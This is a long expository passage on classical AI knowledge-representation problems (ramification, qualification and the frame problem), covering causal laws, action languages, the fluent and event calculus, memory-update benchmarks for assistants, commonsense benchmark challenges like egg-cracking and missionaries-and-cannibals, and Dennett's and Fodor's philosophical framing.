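This formula is true, and it lets someone who sees a closed suitcase with its left latch up conclude that the right latch is down. Thielscher (1997), in *Ramification and Causality*, calls such information evidential and warns against using it to work out what an action causes. The real suitcase has a spring that pushes the lid, but nothing pushes the latches. The constraint leaves this out because it only separates possible states from impossible ones.

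The designer could write every indirect effect into the actions instead of using constraints. Thielscher considers a switch that belongs to n circuits, each with its own second switch and bulb. In a STRIPS-like notation with fixed effects, describing what the shared switch does takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ laws, or 2,048 for ten circuits. PDDL's "when" clauses would reduce this to a few clauses for each bulb, but the designer would still have to find them all, and adding one new constraint could mean revising many actions.

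In 1990 Lifschitz handled a similar case, two switches and a light, by dividing the fluents into two groups. Inertia applied to the switches, which were "in the frame", but not to the light, whose state followed from that of the switches. For the suitcase, this would mean applying inertia to the latches but not to the lid, which gives the correct result for the flip. But if somebody later pushes a latch down again, a real suitcase stays open, and this no longer follows without inertia for the lid. Thielscher argues that some fluents fit neither group, and the lid seems to be one of them.

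### A law with a direction

Lin's remedy was to state what causes what. He added a predicate to the situation calculus, `caused(p, v, s)`, meaning that something causes fluent p to have the truth value v in situation s. The law about the spring becomes:

`holds(leftUp, s) ∧ holds(rightUp, s) → caused(open, true, s)`

If something causes a fluent to be true, then it is true. The reasoner assumes that there are no causes beyond those the axioms require, and that a fluent keeps its value unless something causes it to change. Flipping the left latch causes it to be up. No axiom gives a cause for the right latch to drop, so it stays up. Both latches are then up, which causes the suitcase to open.

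Reading the new law backward is now harmless. If the suitcase is closed and the left latch is up, we can still infer that the right latch is down, but not that anything caused it to be down.

McCain and Turner (1995), in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, turned the same idea into a test for each possible next state. They write a causal law as a rule, `leftUp ∧ rightUp ⇒ open`, which a reasoner may apply only from left to right. Let S be the state before the action, S′ the candidate for the state after it, and E the action's direct effects. The candidate passes if

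`S′ = {L : (S ∩ S′) ∪ E ⊢_C L}`

L is a fluent or its negation, S ∩ S′ contains the facts that hold both before and after the action, and ⊢_C means "yields, by ordinary logic and the causal rules C". In words, the direct effects and the unchanged facts must together yield everything in the new state and nothing else.

In the expected outcome, the right latch stays up and the flip puts the left latch up. From these two facts the rule yields `open`, which completes the state, so this outcome passes. In the rival outcome, the only unchanged fact is that the suitcase is closed. The rule doesn't work backward, so this fact and the left latch being up don't yield "the right latch is down". The rival fails because that change is unexplained.

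If an ordinary constraint replaces the rule, the rival outcome also passes the test. McCain and Turner proved that with constraints their test always gives the same outcomes as minimising change, and that replacing constraints with rules can remove outcomes but never add any.

### When the action cannot happen

Suppose the suitcase is open with both latches up, and somebody tries to close it without touching the latches. With the constraint, closing the lid makes one latch drop, but with the causal rule, no state passes the test, so the action is impossible. *Reasoning about Action* (2011) draws the same conclusion as the causal rule: whoever closes the suitcase must flip at least one latch at the same time.

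The causal rule has therefore supplied a precondition that nobody wrote down. This connects the ramification problem to the qualification problem, and sometimes only the designer can decide which of the two a law belongs to. McCain and Turner adapt an example in which an emperor allows at most one of two blocks to be yellow. The second block is yellow, and someone wants to paint the first one yellow. If the decree is a law about indirect effects, painting the first block changes the colour of the second. If it is a law about what is possible, nobody can paint the first block yellow. The notation has a separate form for each reading:

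`true ⇒ ¬(yellow1 ∧ yellow2)`
`yellow1 ∧ yellow2 ⇒ false`

As constraints in ordinary logic these would be the same formula, so the designer could not express the difference.

The suitcase rule also fails when a person holds the lid down against the spring, as *Reasoning about Action* points out. The designer can add the condition that nobody is holding the lid, but the list of such conditions is endless, as it was for the 1969 telephone call.

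### Do states cause things, or only changes?

In Lin's law, one state of affairs, both latches being up, causes another, the suitcase being open. In *Ramifications and sufficient causes*, part of an online debate, Grünwald (1998) asked whether the suitcase opens because the latches are up or because somebody puts them up. He thought it unclear what has to happen in the world for `caused` to be true. He preferred a predicate for interventions, taken from Judea Pearl's work on causation, because people can usually tell whether an intervention takes place. Lifschitz defended Lin with an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which gravity explains why a table presses on the rug even though gravity is not an event. Erik Sandewall took a middle position, suggesting one formal treatment for chains of changes and another for lasting dependencies like the table's.

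Lin's choice is convenient in the case of the held lid. If someone lifts both latches while holding the lid and lets go a minute later, the suitcase opens although no latch moves at that moment. A law about states, with "nobody is holding the lid" among its conditions, covers this without any addition, whereas a law about changes has to list letting go as a further cause. But Grünwald's question shows that the word "caused" doesn't settle which laws to write, and the designer still has to know about the spring to choose them.

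### Action languages and causal theories

Michael Gelfond and Lifschitz took a different approach to the same goal in 1993, with a small language called A for describing actions. Such action languages read a little like English, and each defines exactly which state an action leads to. In A, the designer writes that flipping the left latch causes it to be up if it was down. The definition of the next state includes inertia, so frame axioms are unnecessary. But A has no laws linking one fluent to another, so the designer must also write that flipping the left latch opens the suitcase if the right latch is up.

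A successor language, B, adds static causal laws, which relate fluents within one state. For example, both latches being up causes the suitcase to be open. *Answer Set Planning* (2022), a survey, explains that a next state in such a language consists of the direct effects, the unchanged fluents and everything that follows from these by the static laws. This is essentially McCain and Turner's test. The survey also notes that static laws can give an action more than one outcome. Suppose two doors are open and, in a draught, the left door shuts if the right one stays open, and vice versa. If opening a window creates a draught, either door may then shut.

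Existing software can run these examples. *Reformulating the Situation Calculus and the Event Calculus* (2014) translates the suitcase example into a program for answer set programming, in which a solver searches for collections of facts that fit a set of rules. To check that the suitcase opens, one has the solver search for a case in which somebody flips the latch and the suitcase does not open. If there is no such case, the theory implies that the suitcase opens.

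McCain and Turner (1997), in *Causal Theories of Action and Change*, dropped the built-in law of inertia and expressed everything with causal rules. According to *Causal Laws and Multi-Valued Fluents* (2023), the rule `F ⇒ G` means that if F is true, then there is a cause for G. With 0 for the time before the flip and 1 for the time after it, inertia for the right latch takes two rules:

`rightUp₀ ∧ rightUp₁ ⇒ rightUp₁`
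`¬rightUp₀ ∧ ¬rightUp₁ ⇒ ¬rightUp₁`

These rules are useful even though they look circular, because the theory accepts a history only if everything true in it has a cause, and the rules count staying the same as having a cause. A latch can therefore stay up without any further cause, but it can drop only if some other rule provides one. To let a fluent change by itself, the designer replaces its inertia rules. The approach also handles simultaneous actions, so if both latches are down and two people flip them together, the suitcase opens. The action language C builds on the same idea, and a program called the Causal Calculator uses it for planning.

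Simultaneous actions can also prevent an indirect effect. In an example from *Extending Classical Logic with Inductive Definitions*, one latch is up and somebody lifts the other. The suitcase opens only if nobody closes the first latch at the same moment. An effect can depend on the absence of another effect, so a program must work out the effects in a suitable order.

### One effect at a time: the fluent calculus

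Michael Thielscher worked out indirect effects one after another. For the suitcase, his causal relationships would be:

`leftUp causes open if rightUp`
`rightUp causes open if leftUp`

A program first computes the direct effect of the flip and gets a temporary state in which both latches are up and the suitcase is still closed. It also keeps a list of effects so far, which contains only `leftUp`. The first relationship applies because `leftUp` is on the list and the right latch is up. The program changes the suitcase to open and adds `open` to the list. The new state satisfies the constraint, so the program can stop. If opening the suitcase set off an alarm, a relationship between `open` and the alarm would apply next.

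The list matters because the same temporary state may need different corrections. Thielscher imagines two switches joined so that they can't both be closed. If one is closed and somebody closes the other, the temporary state has both closed, whichever one the person touched. The switch that nobody touched should spring open, and only the list of effects shows which one that is.

Working out indirect effects step by step also allows outcomes that minimising change would reject. A lamp might light for an instant, trigger a detector and go out again. There would be fewer changes if the detector had never reacted, but the flash caused it to react. Thielscher accepts outcomes like this one as long as each change has a cause.

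He uses a procedure to extract the relationships from the constraints, given a list of which fluents can influence which others, so designers don't have to write them all by hand. For the suitcase, the designer specifies that the latches can influence the lid but not the reverse, which supplies the causal knowledge missing from the constraint.

Thielscher expressed the method in the fluent calculus, a relative of the situation calculus that represents a state as a collection of fluents. An action removes some fluents from the collection, adds others, and leaves the rest unchanged. The representation resembles a STRIPS database, but it is a theory in logic and can leave part of the state unknown.

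### What happened when: the event calculus

Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot designed the event calculus in 1986 as a way to represent events and their effects in logic programs, especially for databases. It starts from a narrative, a record of which events happened and when. Shanahan, in *The Event Calculus Explained*, gives a later version in first-order logic. Its central axiom is:

`holdsAt(f, t2) ← happens(a, t1) ∧ initiates(a, f, t1) ∧ t1 < t2 ∧ ¬clipped(t1, f, t2)`

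A fluent f is true at time t2 if an earlier event made it true and no event in between made it false. If such an event had occurred, f would be `clipped`. For example, if someone flips the left latch up at 9:00, it is still up at 9:05 unless an event in between put it down.

This conclusion rests on the default assumptions that events have only the effects the designer listed and that only the events in the narrative happened. Murray Shanahan obtains both by circumscribing the descriptions of effects and the narrative separately. This rules out the rival outcome of the Yale shooting story, in which the gun unloads itself. That outcome would require waiting to have an extra effect, which the reasoner has already excluded without considering how the story ends.

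An indirect effect can take the form of a formula that derives one effect from another:

`initiates(a, open, t) ← initiates(a, leftUp, t) ∧ holdsAt(rightUp, t)`

Under one formula, any event that puts the left latch up while the right one is up also opens the suitcase. A matching formula covers the right latch. But if both latches are down and someone flips them at the same instant, neither formula applies, because neither latch was up yet. The designer has to add another formula for this case.

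Shanahan's version can also exempt a fluent from inertia. In a variant of the shooting story, someone spins the gun's cylinder before firing, which may or may not leave the gun unloaded. The formula `releases(spin, loaded, t)` leaves both possibilities open, so we can no longer infer whether the victim dies or survives. Shanahan admits that this version is flawed, because the axioms also allow the gun to go from loaded to unloaded and back many times before the shot.

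The table compares how well these formalisms represent four other features of real events.

| Formalism | Narratives | Concurrent actions | Continuous change | Nondeterminism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action languages | as a series of steps | yes in C, not in A | not in the basic languages | yes in B and C, not in A |
| Causal theories | as numbered steps | yes | only in steps | yes |
| Fluent calculus | as a series of actions | with extensions | with extensions | yes, with several laws for one action |
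| Event calculus | yes, with a time for each event | yes | yes, in Shanahan's version | yes, in Shanahan's version |

A formalism that handles two of these difficulties separately may fail when they occur together. In *An assessment of actions with indeterminate and indirect effects*, Herzig and Varzinczak examined the main approaches that attach causal laws to fluents and found that all failed when an action's effects were both uncertain and indirect. Such cases are hard to avoid because, as Lin observes in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indeterminate Effects of Actions*, whether an outcome is certain depends largely on how finely one describes the action.

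### A knowledge graph without causal rules

All the remedies so far need a person to supply causal knowledge. *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (Sharafi and Shahbazi, 2026) derives indirect effects without it. A knowledge graph stores facts about individuals, and an ontology adds general laws and definitions. In the paper's example, a person is "cleared" to enter a laboratory exactly when they have training and a pass. An action inserts and deletes only stated facts. If a trained person receives a pass, the action inserts the fact that they have it, and it follows from the definition that they are cleared.

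Sharafi and Shahbazi set out five conditions for solving the ramification problem and prove that their method meets them:

- The new state obeys every law in the ontology.
- Facts that the action inserts are true, and stated facts that it does not delete remain.
- Everything else that changes is a logical consequence of these direct changes.
- Nobody has to supply a list of indirect effects or causal rules.
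- If an action's effects contradict the ontology, the program reports the contradiction and does not repair it silently.

They also prove that a derived fact can disappear only if every set of stated facts that supported it has lost a member. If a person loses the pass, "cleared" disappears too, unless something else in the graph still implies it.

Under this method, flipping the left latch doesn't make the right one drop, because "the right latch is up" is a stated fact and the flip doesn't delete it. But the method works best for definitions, such as when a person counts as cleared only for as long as the conditions last. If "open" is derived from both latches being up, it stops following as soon as somebody pushes one latch down, although a real suitcase stays open after the cause has gone. Lifschitz's division of fluents into two groups had the same problem.

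Sharafi and Shahbazi acknowledge other limits. If "closed" is a stated fact and the action doesn't delete it, opening the suitcase produces a contradiction, and the designer has to decide what to give up. An action also can't delete a derived fact directly. And if the graph contains "P or Q" and an action makes P false, the program concludes Q, which may be false, a mistake that progression avoids by forgetting.

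### The flight on Friday

An assistant that remembers its user's affairs for months also has to handle indirect effects, but nobody gives it an ontology of the user's life. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that has recorded that its user is free on Friday afternoon and concluded that a review at 3 pm is feasible. It is about to schedule the review when the user mentions a flight that afternoon. A program that compares new messages with old records can correct the record that the user is free, because the flight contradicts it. But no message mentions the review, so the conclusion that it is feasible stays in memory, and the assistant may still book it.

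Truth maintenance deals with this when the reasons for each belief are recorded. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a system that stores these reasons, so that when one fails, the program can withdraw the beliefs that depended on it and have no other support. STRIPS did something similar by attaching to each derived formula the basic facts it was derived from. In both cases the program receives the dependencies or creates them as it reasons, but people rarely state them in conversation.

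Wang and colleagues' program, StateGraph, uses a language model to find these dependencies. It first looks for pairs of records that might be connected, for example because they concern the same task or because the user said "since" or "so we can". For each pair, it then checks whether the second record would still hold if the first were no longer valid and all other evidence stayed the same. If not, the dependency is strict. If the first record only helps to support the second, the dependency is weak. When a record later fails, StateGraph follows the strict dependencies and withdraws any record that has no independent support. It marks a weakly dependent record as uncertain if nothing else supports it.

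To test this, they wrote 50 cases for a benchmark called StateChangeBench. In one, a parcel with a gift note is addressed to 12 Elm Street. A courier label uses that address, a Thursday delivery estimate uses the label's route, and an email announcing the delivery is waiting to be sent. The user then changes the address to 88 Oak Avenue. The label, estimate and email, which are one, two and three steps removed from the address, should no longer be treated as valid, but the gift note should remain valid. StateGraph got all four right.

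Ten of the 50 cases have no indirect consequences, 15 have consequences of depth one, 15 of depth two, and ten go deeper. In 17 cases, some record seems to need withdrawing but should stay or only become uncertain, for instance because it has other support. The scores below combine the share of affected records that a system withdrew with the share of its withdrawals that were correct. A perfect score is 100.

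| System | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| StateGraph | 82.7 | 79.3 | 75.1 |
| CUPMem, an earlier memory system that Wang and colleagues rebuilt | 75.8 | 62.9 | 49.1 |
| The full history given to the model | 72.5 | 57.8 | 42.6 |
| Retrieval of similar records | 20.8 | 10.6 | 5.4 |

Every system does worse on longer chains, but StateGraph's lead over CUPMem grows from 6.9 points to 26. Without the step that follows dependencies onward, StateGraph's score on the deepest cases falls from 75.1 to 17.9. But when Wang and colleagues had the program withdraw every dependent record it reached, the share of valid records it wrongly withdrew rose from 5.2 to 25 per cent. As in the suitcase example, an assistant needs both a way to find what a change affects and the law of inertia to keep everything else as it was.

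These results are early evidence. The deepest group has only ten cases, and Wang and colleagues ran no significance tests and used one model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, with its reasoning mode off. The search for possible connections found only 62.5 per cent of the true dependencies. The same model proposes the dependencies and checks them, so it may make the same mistake twice. People find the judgement difficult too. On the cases that two annotators both labelled, they agreed completely about depth but only moderately about the type of dependency, with a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Wang and colleagues left out the results on what the assistant does next because their records were incomplete, so they have not yet measured how often it would still book the review.

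## Cracking an egg: everyday tasks as tests for formal theories

The stories about Fred and the suitcase are short, and each isolates one difficulty. A theorist can get such a story right with axioms that are useless for anything else, so in the late 1990s researchers began challenging each other to formalize ordinary household tasks. One of the best-known challenges came in 1997, when Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, asked for a formal account of cracking a raw egg into a bowl.

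### The task and its variants

A cook knocks an egg against the edge of a glass bowl, and the shell cracks in half. The cook then holds the egg over the bowl and pulls the halves apart, and the contents fall gently in. The theorist has to write axioms from which it follows that all the contents end up in the bowl, the yolk is unbroken and the cook is holding two pieces of shell.

Davis then asks what happens if the cook hits the egg very fast or very slowly, lays it in the bowl and presses steadily, or tries to peel it like a hard-boiled egg. The bowl might be upside down, smaller than the egg, or made of loose-leaf paper or soft clay. The cook might also try the procedure on a hard-boiled egg, a coconut or an M&M.

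For the normal case, two simple formulas go a long way:

`egg(e) ∧ bowl(b) → holds(cracked(e), do(hit(e, b), s))`
`holds(cracked(e), s) ∧ holds(over(e, b), s) → holds(inside(contents(e), b), do(pullApart(e), s))`

The formulas imply that if the cracked egg is over the bowl, its contents end up inside. But the first formula is false for a paper bowl, which gives way, and the second is false for an upside-down bowl. The formulas imply nothing about a coconut. Speed is a bigger problem because `hit(e, b)` has no argument for it, so the theorist must add one and rewrite every formula that mentions hitting.

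The variants are the real test because a theory can handle the normal case with axioms that simply state the answer. To handle the variants too, it has to include the reasons for the outcome, for example that eggshell is brittle, glass is hard, and a bowl holds liquid only when its opening faces up.

In *Problem Page*, Miller and Morgenstern collected more than twenty such problems, from baking cookies to planning a surprise birthday present. They ask that a solution cover a wide range of variants and that its core be reusable for other problems. They also advise suspicion of any solution reached without difficulty. Davis thought very few of the problems were solvable without considerable simplification, and the egg problem is not one of the two he named as solvable.

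Patrick Hayes contributed a "cruel and unusual" version of the Yale shooting problem. It replaces the wait with one of six things that can happen to the loaded gun, such as being left alone for five minutes, locked in a safe for two years or put in a ten-ton stamping mill. Hayes asks the same about a red-hot branding iron and a small crucible of volatile poison, which makes 18 cases. The law of inertia works well for a gun in a safe, but after two years the iron will be cold and the poison may have evaporated. To get these cases right, the theorist needs to know which things change when nobody touches them.

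### Three theories and a simulation

Vladimir Lifschitz, Leora Morgenstern and Murray Shanahan worked independently on the egg-cracking problem, and all three had formalizations by 1998. Morgenstern published hers in 2001 and Shanahan his in 2004.

Morgenstern calls her theory "mid-sized" in her abstract on PhilArchive. It is larger than treatments of the Yale shooting and suitcase problems, which need only a handful of axioms, and much smaller than CYC, a project to write down common sense in general. She chose this size so that parts of the theory would be substantial enough to reuse and the egg-cracking problem could test existing theories of commonsense reasoning.

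Shanahan used the event calculus in *An Attempt to Formalise a Non-Trivial Benchmark Problem in Common Sense Reasoning*. He complained that most logic-based AI research produces new logics and studies their properties, with little effort to express common sense in them. He also asked how a robot's interaction with the world might give the symbols in such a theory their meaning.

Johnston and Williams (2007), in *A Generic Framework for Approximate Simulation in Commonsense Reasoning Systems*, judged all three theories brittle when applied to the variants. They were promoting a rival method, but they were right that it is hard to describe in logic how a liquid flows from an egg into a bowl, a difficulty Morgenstern had discussed herself.

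Their own program, Slick, simulates the egg. It represents the shell as 60 small masses with 90 joins between them, and a join snaps if stretched too far. At each moment the program keeps every mass where it was by default, then corrects its position for momentum, gravity and other forces. A gentle knock leaves the egg whole and a very hard one may break the bowl, though nobody wrote a rule for either case. If the bowl is too small, the egg overflows. Simulating a coconut or a clay bowl requires a different shape and different values for properties such as rigidity.

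Simulation handles speed, shape and material better than a formula for each case. But Johnston and Williams ran no formal comparison, and the simulation they illustrate shows an egg dropped on a table and does not include the cook's fingers. They also had to adjust the shell's properties until it cracked as expected. Simulations run only forward in time, and Johnston acknowledges in *The Toy Box Problem (and a Preliminary Solution)* that they are not well suited to explaining how a mess got onto the floor. He later combined simulation with logic for this reason.

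### Missionaries, cannibals and elaboration tolerance

The variants test a formalism's "elaboration tolerance", a term McCarthy (2003) introduced in *Elaboration Tolerance*. A formalism is more elaboration tolerant the more easily someone can revise a description written in it when circumstances change or something new comes up. Ideally, one only has to add a sentence.

His example was an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals want to cross a river in a boat that holds two. The cannibals will eat the missionaries if they ever outnumber them on either bank. Saul Amarel represented each state by three digits, which give the number of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the first bank. The start is 331, the goal is 000, and there are only 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations. A student can easily write a program that finds the solution, which takes eleven crossings.

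McCarthy objected that this representation contains no facts about rivers, boats or people. A person has already done the work of turning the story into digits. A programmer could cheat even more by writing a program that just prints the answer. To rule out cheating, McCarthy proposed requiring one program to solve a whole set of related problems, using background knowledge that nobody had written specially for them. He listed 20 elaborations of the puzzle, including these:

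| Change to the story | What the theorist has to do |
|---|---|
| The boat is a rowboat | Add a sentence, which should make no difference |
| There is a bridge | Add sentences; the boat can stay |
| Only one missionary and one cannibal can row | Add sentences about who can row and what happens without a rower |
| There are four missionaries and four cannibals | Replace the number three, since adding "there are four" would contradict it |
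| Three missionaries alone with a cannibal can convert him | Make "is a missionary" a fluent, so that it can change |
| The boat leaks, and someone must bail while another rows | Allow simultaneous actions |

Four missionaries and four cannibals can't cross in a boat for two, unless one of the missionaries is Jesus, who can walk beside the boat. McCarthy's formula for the boat's capacity, slightly simplified, is:

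`crossable(group, s) → 0 < size(group) < 3`

One can leave Jesus out of the count, but that means finding this formula and altering it, which McCarthy called "education by brain surgery". He also tried adding a sentence:

`crossable(group, s) → crossable(group ∪ {Jesus}, s)`

He thought this looked like a cheat because it does not mention walking on water. It also conflicts with the original limit. If two ordinary people could cross, the new sentence would imply that they could cross with Jesus as a group of three, which exceeds the limit. The two formulas together therefore imply that no two ordinary people can cross, so the theorist has to alter the limit after all.

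The wording of a story can matter. Tom Costello suggested a version in which the boat holds one person fewer than the number of missionaries. With three missionaries, the boat holds two, so the puzzle is unchanged. But if there are four, the boat holds three and everyone can still cross. A formalism that keeps only the logical consequences of the original story loses the difference between the two wordings.

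McCarthy did not know how to write a situation calculus theory that would tolerate even most of his elaborations. English descriptions tolerate them much better, but only because readers supply so much background knowledge. Gustafsson and Kvarnström (2004), in *Elaboration Tolerance through Object-Orientation*, used methods from object-oriented programming. They thought it was time to model larger domains because researchers had wholly or partly solved some of the classical problems.

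### Oars and potatoes: the qualification problem

The puzzle contains no mention of oars, and nobody who solves it worries about them. If there is one oar on each bank and two people need both oars to cross, the usual solution fails at its first step, when two cannibals get into the boat. One of them has to cross alone, fetch the other oar and come back, and then the original solution works.

This is the qualification problem, which had already arisen in the telephone call example of 1969. In the standard example, turning a car's key starts the engine unless the battery is flat, the tank is empty or somebody has pushed a potato into the tailpipe. A designer could make "no potato in the tailpipe" a precondition, but a rag would then need another, and so on without end. Even with a finite list, the driver would have to prove that each obstacle was absent before concluding that the car would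 start, yet hardly anyone looks in the tailpipe first.

The usual answer is a default. With `Ab` for "abnormal", as in McCarthy's axiom for inertia, one can write:

`¬Ab(start, s) → holds(running, do(start, s))`
`holds(potato, s) → Ab(start, s)`

Circumscription minimizes abnormality, so a theory with no information about the tailpipe implies that there is no potato in it and that the car will start. A driver who learns of a potato withdraws both conclusions. To allow for flat batteries, the designer adds a formula without changing the others, but in Reiter's method the designer would have to rewrite the action's precondition axiom.

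McCarthy treats the oars the same way. A crossing is abnormal if there are more people in the boat than oars. He admits this is ad hoc, because if somebody later enlarged the boat to hold three people, the formula would require a third oar.

With the default, the driver doesn't have to prove that there is no potato, but the designer still has to know that a potato would matter. Without the second formula, the theory still implies that the car will start, even when the potato is added as a fact. A person who has never heard of the trick can work out that the potato matters from the fact that exhaust has to escape. A theory would need axioms about engines and gases to do the same, so a list of exceptions can't replace an understanding of how the car works.

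A simple default also fails to account for evidence that makes an obstacle likely without proving it. If the driver sees children running from the car with a sack of potatoes, this does not prove that a potato is in the tailpipe, so the theory still implies that the car will start. The designer could add a formula about suspicious children, but would again have to foresee the case.

Evidence about the outcome causes a different difficulty. McCarthy's axioms for the river run into the Yale shooting problem if one simply minimises abnormality. He avoided this with chronological minimisation, which is unreliable when the premises include later events, as in Kautz's stolen car problem. A reasoner therefore can't start from the fact that the party never arrived and work out what went wrong.

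Some of the assumptions also depend on trusting the storyteller. McCarthy drew on the philosopher Paul Grice, who studied what listeners can infer when they assume that a speaker is not trying to mislead them. Listeners can infer that there is no bridge because the storyteller would have mentioned one, but a traveller at a real river cannot rule out a bridge this way. The birthday problem in Miller and Morgenstern's collection tests whether a theory goes too far in assuming that whatever is not mentioned is absent. In the problem, two people plan a present for their sister two weeks ahead, and Davis counts it as a weakness if a theory implies that nothing else will happen in those two weeks.

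In *NRAC Panel Discussion on Theory Evaluation*, an online debate chaired by Morgenstern, Hayes doubted that the car example shows a need for nonmonotonic logic. Someone who hears that a car exists assumes that it works, then drops the assumption on hearing that it is out of petrol. Hayes suggested that understanding the new sentence might involve deleting the old assumption, and that the reasoning that follows might be ordinary deduction. This could be right, but it leaves much of the problem unsolved, because something must still determine which assumption to delete.

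### What a solution measures

In the same debate, Hayes argued that nobody can test a logic by itself, because a theory's answers also depend on its axioms. If a theory gives the wrong answer, a cleverer person might have got the right one from the same logic with better axioms, and a right answer may be due to the axioms rather than the logic.

The egg problem is open to this objection. Davis published his variants together with the task, so theorists could read them before writing any axioms. Three people each produced a theory. If one theory handles a paper bowl better than the others, the reason may be the formalism or its author's skill. The community was also small. Davis, Lifschitz, Morgenstern and Shanahan all sat on the programme committee of Common Sense 98, the symposium that hosted an early version of the problem page.

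There is no agreed way to score the results either. Johnston and Williams found no standard measure of elaboration tolerance, and Johnston says these problems are deliberately vague, because a precise target would tempt people to tune their systems to it. But vague tests depend heavily on the judge, who can be wrong. McCarthy originally wrote that if the boat holds three people, four missionaries and four cannibals can cross but five of each cannot. Joohyung Lee later showed that five of each can. In another elaboration, a cannibal alone in the boat steals it with probability 1/10, and McCarthy wanted a program to infer that the plan succeeds with probability 0.9. In the usual solution, however, a cannibal rows alone four times. If the risk is independent each time, the plan succeeds with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

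The reply is that a test of a representation should work this way. McCarthy and Hayes had separated the facts a machine needs from the mechanism that uses them, and asking a person to write down the facts directly tests whether a formalism can express them. In Morgenstern's panel, David Poole argued for judging a modelling language by whether someone can get efficiently from an informal problem to a solution. On that view, the test should include the theorist's knowledge, just as a trial of a programming language includes the programmer's.

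This is a good defence of the practice as a test of formalisms. But a solved problem is not evidence that a machine has common sense, because the person who wrote the axioms supplied that knowledge. The test would be fairer if the theorist had to settle on the axioms before someone else chose the variants, and then count how many formulas had to change.

The panellists proposed other remedies. Erik Sandewall wanted researchers to define classes of scenarios precisely and prove which ones each logic handles correctly, instead of waiting for the next counterexample. Hayes answered that such proofs would not show whether the definitions matched common sense. Shanahan preferred to put a theory into a robot and see whether the robot did what it was supposed to. Hayes admired this work but pointed out that a robot's sensors and construction also affect its success, which makes it even harder to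 isolate the logic's contribution.

In Johnston's toy box problem, a robot gets a box of toys it has never seen and a chance to play with them. It must then predict how these toys, and new ones of similar shape or material, will behave, and put them all away without breaking any. The designer can supply general physics but can't write axioms about a particular toy in advance, so the robot has to find out for itself which ones are fragile.

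## Dennett's robots: how to know what is relevant

A robot that knows which toys are fragile still has to think of that fact before it drops one. This difficulty rarely arises in formal theories of action, because the theorist includes only the facts that matter to the story. Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) opens with a tale of three robots that have the facts they need and fail anyway. Dennett, a philosopher of mind, kept the name "frame problem" but used it for the wider relevance problem of how a mind finds what matters.

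### Three robots and a bomb

The first robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb that will soon go off. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 finds the key and pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but has not worked out that pulling the wagon out will also bring out the bomb.

The designers then build R1D1, a "robot-deducer" that works out the side effects of an action before acting. It proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes just after the robot starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels.

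Their last model, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. As the bomb ticks, the designers shout at it to do something. It replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications, and that it puts each one on a list as soon as it finds it irrelevant. It is still sitting outside the room when the bomb goes off again.

R1 cannot derive indirect effects. Dennett traces its mistake to the STRIPS convention that an action changes only what its description lists. R1D1 can derive indirect effects but can't choose which to derive first or when to stop. R2D1 can test implications for relevance, but it tests them one after another, so ignoring a fact takes as much work as using it. Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who argues that more axioms would not help because an axiom can only permit further conclusions. Adding axioms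 about relevance would leave all the unwanted theorems in place and produce new ones stating that they are irrelevant.

Reiter's method would save the battery, at least on paper. Regression starts from a question and works backward, so it never considers the walls. The question is whether the battery will be broken if the robot pulls out the wagon and the bomb then explodes:

`broken(Battery, do(explode(Bomb), do(pullOut(Wagon), S0)))`

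An explosion breaks whatever is beside the bomb, so a battery that is intact so far will survive only if the bomb is not beside it once the wagon is outside. Given a further axiom that things together on the wagon stay together when it moves, the robot only needs to check where the battery and the bomb are now. Both are on the wagon, so the plan fails and the robot needs another one.

But a designer had to decide that explosions, positions and wagons belong in the axioms, and someone had to pose the question. Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, shows how easily the relevant facts change. If the battery were on the floor, a robot picking it up could ignore the fact that the bomb was on the wagon. If it were −100 °C outside, cold enough to freeze the bomb, the robot could safely pull out the wagon, and the temperature, which it had never considered,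 would become relevant.

A designer can foresee such things for one room, but before the bomb went off, a robot that knew as much as an adult would have to find the temperature among everything else it knew. McCarthy and Hayes asked how to write down briefly what an action leaves unchanged, while Dennett asks how an agent that already has the knowledge finds the few facts that matter.

### The midnight snack

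Dennett called the frame problem "a new, deep epistemological problem" that AI had brought to light and generations of philosophers had missed. His example is making a midnight snack from the turkey, mayonnaise and beer in the fridge. This takes hardly any thought, but it depends on knowing that beer poured into a glass is no longer in the bottle, and that a hand holding the jar can't also spread with the knife. People also know that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives and that a slice of bread is smaller than Mount Everest. Dennett put the number of such facts in the trillions.

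Nobody goes through them all on the way to the fridge. Yet a person who found the beer glass glued to the shelf would be surprised, and surprise requires having expected something else. Dennett proposed that a snack-making robot should, at a minimum, be surprised by the glued glass too.

Dennett denied that the frame problem is the problem of induction, which is how past experience can justify beliefs about the future. Suppose R1D1 knows the correct probability of everything. It gives a probability of 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It still has to pick out the belief about the bomb as the relevant one. The philosopher James Fetzer later argued that the frame problem is a case of the problem of induction, because both concern which inferences about the future are justified.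 Dennett's example answers him well, since the robot already has the correct probabilities and must still work out which of them is relevant.

Many philosophers cared about this problem because they held a computational theory of mind, which says that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like representations. Such a theory has to explain how the operations reach the right representations in time. Dennett compared philosophers who skip this explanation to people who explain how a magician saws a woman in half by saying that he only makes it look that way. When asked how he does that, they answer that it isn't their department. Dennett argued that anyone who thinks it must be possible to explain how people think has the same problem, whether or not they care about robots.

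### Hamlet's problem

The philosopher Jerry Fodor accepted the computational theory for much of the mind but thought it failed to explain how people judge relevance. His argument, as Shanahan presents it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares everyday reasoning with science. When scientists weigh a theory, evidence from any field may turn out to be relevant, and the same is true when someone works out what an action will lead to. Fodor called such reasoning "informationally unencapsulated", meaning that nothing fixes in advance which information may bear on it. Analogy is the purest case, because it applies knowledge from a subject that had seemed unrelated.

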